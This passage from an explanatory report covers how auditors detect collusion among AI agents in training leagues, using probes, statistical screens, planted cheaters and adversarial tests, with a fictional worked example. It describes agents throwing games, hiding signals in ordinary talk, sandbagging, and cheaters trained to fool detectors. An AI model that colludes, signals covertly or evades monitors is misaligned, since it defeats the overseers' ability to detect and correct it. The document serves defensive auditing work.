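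The researchers then tested the probes on blackjack, a game that wasn't in the training data. In 20 games, a player who was counting cards hid the count in ordinary table talk so that a partner knew when to bet more. Another 20 games were honest. For each of four models, the best method achieved an *AUROC* of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive game scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A Claude Sonnet monitor that read the conversations, given a few examples, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

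An auditor wouldn't know in advance which method would work best. Even an AUROC of 0.99 can produce many false accusations when collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 games are collusive and scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. A threshold that flags 1% of honest games would catch about 83 collusive games and wrongly flag 99 honest ones. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which the probes still ranked agents well after the agents learned they were being monitored, but a fixed threshold could miss many more colluders than before.

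Rose and colleagues found that the probes transferred only partially to environments where nobody had told the agents to collude, which is the case that matters most for a league. Reading the messages would have helped little in one of these environments, where the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

A probe also can't show what caused an agent's behaviour. Rose and colleagues considered requiring proof that the agents would have acted differently without their messages, but dropped this from their working definition because it requires rerunning events with the messages removed. The people running a league can do such reruns when a probe flags a game, by restoring it to just before a suspected signal, changing the signal, and playing the rest many times.

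### Networks without language

Only the tests that use messages or written reasoning require a language model. The others can work on a StarCraft or Go network with some changes:

| Test | How to run it on a game-playing network | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the opponent's identity | Replace any name or rating in the input with one the network already knows | The network may recognise the opponent's style |
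| Change possible signals | Have another agent play the opening | The new opening may suit one side better |
| Replace the partner | Put an equally strong agent in its seat | Honest results also depend on style |
| Erase memory | Clear what the network has stored about the opening moves | Honest agents lose useful information too |
| Remove the incentive | Change the stakes shown in the input, or the selection rule in further training | A frozen network with no sign of the stakes can't respond |
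| Fine-tune a copy | Train it on strong games from outside the league | Honest agents also improve |
| Add noise to the weights | Play many games at each noise level | The effect may be too small to interpret |
| Probe activations | Train the probe on planted cases of throwing | It may recognise only the kinds of throwing that someone planted |

Taylor, Jang, Rose and their colleagues tested only language models, so their success rates don't apply to these networks. Replacing the partner might work better without language. Cahyono cites research on simple pricing programs whose collusion broke down when they met a new rival, because each had learned to respond to one partner. But in the pricing experiments described earlier, some collusion survived between programs that hadn't trained together, so an auditor should try several replacements, including some from separate training runs.

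## Running a full audit: a worked example

In this fictional example, 100 language-model agents play a two-player board game in a league. Each agent's prompt includes the standings, and every day the league replaces its weakest agents with copies of its strongest. The agents steadily improve against a set of fixed outside programs for 20 days, and then their results stay flat for ten. Agents often stop improving for innocent reasons, but the developers pause training, freeze every agent and call in an auditor.

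The auditor doesn't know that five agents with the same parent have learned to lose to one another whenever the opponent is close to being replaced. Five agents form ten pairs, so 10 of the league's 4,950 pairs collude.

### Why most first alarms are false

The auditor begins with a quick screen of every pair. It takes the games in which one agent was close to replacement, and checks whether that agent won more often than Elo predicted. Suppose this catches 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 9 of the 10 colluding pairs and about 49 of the 4,940 honest pairs, so the chance that a flagged pair is colluding is

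$$\frac{10 \times 0.90}{10 \times 0.90 + 4{,}940 \times 0.01} = \frac{9}{58.4} \approx 15\%$$

Catching all ten colluding pairs would raise this only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 65%. In 2000, the security researcher Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

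If the 49 honest pairs flagged by the screen are scattered at random, they involve about 63 different agents, so removing every agent in a flagged pair based on the screen alone would remove most of the league.

### A second test with different errors

Suppose the auditor gives the 58 flagged pairs a second test of equal quality. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 8 colluding pairs fail again, along with 0.5 honest pairs on average. About 94% of the pairs that fail both tests are then colluding, but the auditor has missed about two of the ten colluding pairs.

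If the second test just repeats the first on new games, it will remove false alarms caused by luck but not those caused by a bad prediction. Say A honestly beats B more often than Elo predicts because its style works well against B's, and A was in danger of replacement much more often than B. The first test flags this pair because A did better than predicted in most of the games examined. The second test will flag the pair again for the same reason.

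The value of the second test therefore depends on how often it repeats the first test's mistakes:

| Honest flagged pairs that also fail the second test | Honest pairs left | Share of remaining pairs that collude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.5 | 94% |
| 10% | 5 | 62% |
| 50% | 25 | 25% |
| 100% | 49 | 14% |

The auditor should choose a second test that doesn't use the Elo prediction. Randomising the stakes would work, because the auditor could then compare how B plays against A when B knows that A is in danger and when B doesn't. Another option is to measure how much one player's actions reveal about another's. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) used this method to detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*. Honest opponents also react to each other, so the auditor would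 need honest games for comparison.

Tests can share an assumption even when they use different data. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compared the internal activity of four language-model agents and looked for concepts that only two of them shared. The method needs no examples of collusion, but it assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When agents had the same role, its average AUROC across four models was 0.92. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, in scenarios that gave agents different roles and allowed only one observation of each. In a league, honest agents with the same parent might also share concepts, and might share a weakness that triggers an Elo-based screen, so both tests could wrongly flag them.

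Adding tests can produce more false alarms if the auditor flags any pair that fails a few of them. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 1.7% of honest pairs would fail at least two. That is 83 pairs, more than the original screen flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a more extreme example with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. Matching 15 particular indicators by chance is practically impossible, but flagging everyone who matches any 15 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. The auditor should therefore specify the confirming test in advance.

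In the fictional league, the randomised-stakes test leaves eight colluding pairs and perhaps one honest pair. All eight come from the same five agents, so the auditor also tests the two remaining pairs in that group. The clustering suggests collusion, but five agents with one parent could have inherited an honest quirk, such as playing badly whenever a prompt mentions replacement. The test includes control messages to rule this out.

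### Measuring the audit itself

So far the 90% and 1% figures have been assumptions. To measure them, the developers can plant agents that throw a known share of games to particular opponents, for example 5%, 10% or 20%, and see how many of these agents the auditor finds. A small number of plants gives only a rough estimate. If the auditor catches 18 of 20 planted pairs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

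Estimating the false-alarm rate takes far more cases. Twenty-five honest agents form 300 pairs, and if none of them fails the screen, the rate is probably below about 1%. This is approximate because pairs that share an agent aren't independent. Ordinary honest pairs also can't show how often the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, because so few of them fail the first. To measure that, the developers need honest agents that are likely to fail the first test, such as agents in a cycle, weak agents and agents that have forgotten how to play an old opponent. The poker experiment by Mazrooei and colleagues included accidental colluders for a similar reason.

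Rose and colleagues saw both kinds of error when they asked language-model judges to find the card-counting games described earlier. In one set-up, a judge with no details of the threat flagged all 20 collusive games and all 20 honest ones, so it would have scored perfectly if tested only on collusive games. When they told it what to look for, it caught 19 collusive games but still flagged 9 honest ones. In another set-up, the judges flagged no honest games, but the uninformed judge caught only 1 of 20 collusive games and the informed one caught 3.

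The plants should also vary in how blatant they are. In an analogous case from human peer review, *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) added simulated rings of reviewers to data from a machine-learning conference. The rings had 2 to 150 members and used seven kinds of manipulation, from giving one another top marks to shifting scores by a tenth of the scale. One of the paper's three tests found blatant rings of about 80 or more members but missed subtle ones even at 150.

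They also measured how well the tests worked in combination. Each test produced its own list of suspects. Combining all the lists caught about 80% of the ring, but only about 55% of the people listed belonged to it. Keeping only people who appeared on at least two lists raised the share who were members above 90% for large rings, but caught only about 20% of the ring. An auditor could investigate everyone on the longer list, starting with those on the shorter one.

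The people running the tests shouldn't know which agents are plants. In the sandbagging contest, Taylor and colleagues hid from the investigators how the models had been trained, and a referee enforced the rules. To check their labels, they required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it, and each honest model to lose no more than 5 points compared with the model it came from. A league needs similar checks, because an "honest" decoy that picked up a habit of losing would distort the measured false-alarm rate.

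Even a blinded test can overstate a detector's accuracy if the auditor built the detector using the same kinds of cheating that appear in the test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) avoids this problem when testing a detector for concealed AI training on computer chips. The researchers developed 20 families of evasion over five rounds. To test the detector on one family, they trained it on all the others. A league could similarly train a detector on agents that throw games by a single blunder and test it on agents that lose through many small errors.

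### Cheaters that adapt

Planted agents don't change their behaviour when a detector catches them, but a learning agent might. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, trained a cheater and a detector against each other. The cheater could see hidden information, such as the next cards in blackjack, and learned when to use it and when to play like an honest player. It maximised

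$$J(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-D)\right]$$

where J is its average reward in the game, D is the detector's estimate of the probability that it cheated, and λ sets how much it cares about being caught.

When λ was small, the detector did better than it had before this training, because it trained on a wider range of cheating. When λ was 1 or more, its AUROC fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, so it barely distinguished cheaters from honest players. The cheaters still scored higher than honest players, and at an AUROC of 0.6 they kept about 30–40% of the advantage of unrestricted cheating. They kept more of it when Park and colleagues stopped updating the detector.

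These were small single-player games about hidden information, and the cheater received the detector's exact score during training, which a real cheater might not. But an auditor could use the same method to test a league's detectors. On a separate copy of the league, the developers would reward B for A's survival, subtract a penalty when the detector flags the pair, and increase the penalty until detection fails. They would then report how much B can still help A. Evasion matters much less if B can change A's chance of survival by only 1% than if B can change it by 30%.

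The same procedure is dangerous in the league itself. Adding a detector's score to the agents' reward could teach them to collude in ways that are harder to detect, as could a judge that penalises clumsy collusion. Rejecting a finished run that fails a test puts much less pressure on the agents to evade detection than penalising every suspicious game, but rejecting runs until one passes can still select for evasion.

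The auditor should therefore reserve at least one test that isn't used to train or select agents. Taylor and colleagues applied this rule in their contest by allowing the team that prepared the models to train them to fool tests based only on their outputs, but not to train them against detectors of internal activity.

### Which methods find which kinds of collusion

The entries below assume enough games and accurate records of who played.

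| Method | One-way throwing | Balanced trading | Losing on a signal | Arranged draws | League-wide collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals from ratings | Yes | No, averages don't change | Yes, if the signal is common in the log | Yes, if the honest draw rate is known | No, the ratings treat it as normal |
| Effect of stakes | Only if it varies with the stakes | Yes, if need decides who loses | Only if the signal follows the stakes | Only if they vary with the stakes | Yes, if it varies with the stakes |
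| Order of a pair's results | No | Yes, if agents take turns | No | No | Yes, for simple turn-taking |
| Moves graded by an outside evaluator | Yes | Yes, both agents make errors | Yes, in games with the signal | Weak, since a safe move may cost little | Yes, if the evaluator is independent |
| Trained attacker | Only a resulting weakness | Only a resulting weakness | Rarely, unless it finds the signal | Only a resulting weakness | Weaknesses, but not their cause |
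| Randomised changes to names, openings or memory | Yes, if the change removes the trigger | Yes, if the change removes the trigger | Yes, if the auditor changes the signal | Yes, if the change removes the trigger | Yes, if the change removes the trigger |
| Outside opponents | Yes, inside and outside results differ | Weak | Yes, inside and outside results differ | Yes, draws become rarer | Yes |

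A probe of internal activity could help with any column if the auditor had planted similar cases to train it on. For signals, Slany and Kienreich argue that collusion is essentially undetectable when a perfectly reasonable move triggers it. An auditor can still show that the move makes B lose, but cannot show that the player who made it was signalling.

League-wide collusion defeats any method that looks for unusual agents. Rabinovitz and colleagues found that rings of colluding reviewers became easier to detect as they grew, but only until they included about half the reviewers and their behaviour became the norm. Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining as a test for collusion among pricing programs, and it might help here too. In a league where everyone arranges draws, the auditor could retrain one agent against frozen copies of the rest, rewarding it only for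 winning. A large, quick improvement would suggest that the others had been passing up wins, although honest agents with an ordinary weakness would also be easy to beat.

### Responses and their costs

Quarantine is the easiest response to reverse. The developers stop matching the five suspects with other agents and keep frozen copies as evidence. The league loses some variety, especially if one of the five is the only agent that plays a particular strategy. A copy from before the collusion can sometimes take that agent's place.

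The developers can also recalculate the ratings without the games the five agents played against each other. They have to remove all of these games because nobody can tell exactly which ones the agents threw. This corrects the ratings, but it doesn't undo what the networks learned or bring back honest agents that the league replaced while keeping the suspects.

Developers can undo the learned collusion by returning to a checkpoint from before it began, if they can find out when that was. With 30 daily checkpoints, the auditor can test the middle one, rule out half the period, and repeat, which takes about five tests. This works only if the collusion didn't come and go. Suppose it first appears on day 20. Going back to day 19 discards eleven days of training, and the collusion may return if the incentive is still there.

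Changing the matchmaker can weaken that incentive. Economic research cited in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) finds that collusion is easier when a small group meets repeatedly and its members can observe one another. The league could hide names and standings, limit rematches near a replacement deadline, and choose survivors by their results against outside opponents. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, 2023) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that three such changes to a game can reduce collusion between learning agents. However, limiting rematches makes practice less useful, because the matchmaker can't keep giving an agent the opponents it finds hardest.

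Independently trained opponents are less likely to share the family's habits, and they give every agent some games against players that try to win. However, each one needs its own training run, and the league's agents learn little from playing a weak one.

The most ambitious option is to train every agent on the best play that any of them found. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests this for models that avoid good behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. If one agent slips and plays well, all of them learn from it. To keep their skill hidden, the agents would have to agree exactly on what none of them may do, and agree again after each slip. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of revealing a strong line of play, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, compared with 5% for a group of five. Slips by agents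 from the same family would be correlated, so the larger group's real advantage would be smaller.

The evidence for this approach is mixed. Redwood Research reports that training on good examples usually removed trained underperformance, even in new settings. It also reports that reinforcement learning worked too slowly to suggest that one slip would quickly lead to others. In the programming test by Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning worked even on models that had resisted reinforcement learning, although the good examples came from a smaller model. In a league, the developers would need an outside evaluator to choose the best play, because an agent may have won a game that its opponent threw. Training every agent on the same play would also reduce the variety that the league is meant to provide.

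How readily developers act on an alarm also matters. In *Cheating in Ranking Systems*, Dery, Hermel and Jelnov (2019) modelled an app store that uses an imperfect detector to ban apps with fake reviews. When app developers cheated only some of the time, both missed cheats and false accusations led to more cheating. False accusations did so because they reduced the benefit of being honest. Dery and colleagues therefore recommend that a store with an accurate detector publish its error rates. Their model is of human developers, so it applies to trained agents only by analogy, and agents that can read could use published details of how the detector works to evade it.

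In the fictional league, the developers roll training back to day 19, hide the standings and choose which agents survive by their results against outside programs. They quarantine the five later agents as known cases for checking future detectors. After another ten days of training, the auditor runs the original screen and a test that nobody has used on the league before. If only the new test raises an alarm, the auditor must work out whether it is a false alarm or the agents have found a way to collude that the screen misses.
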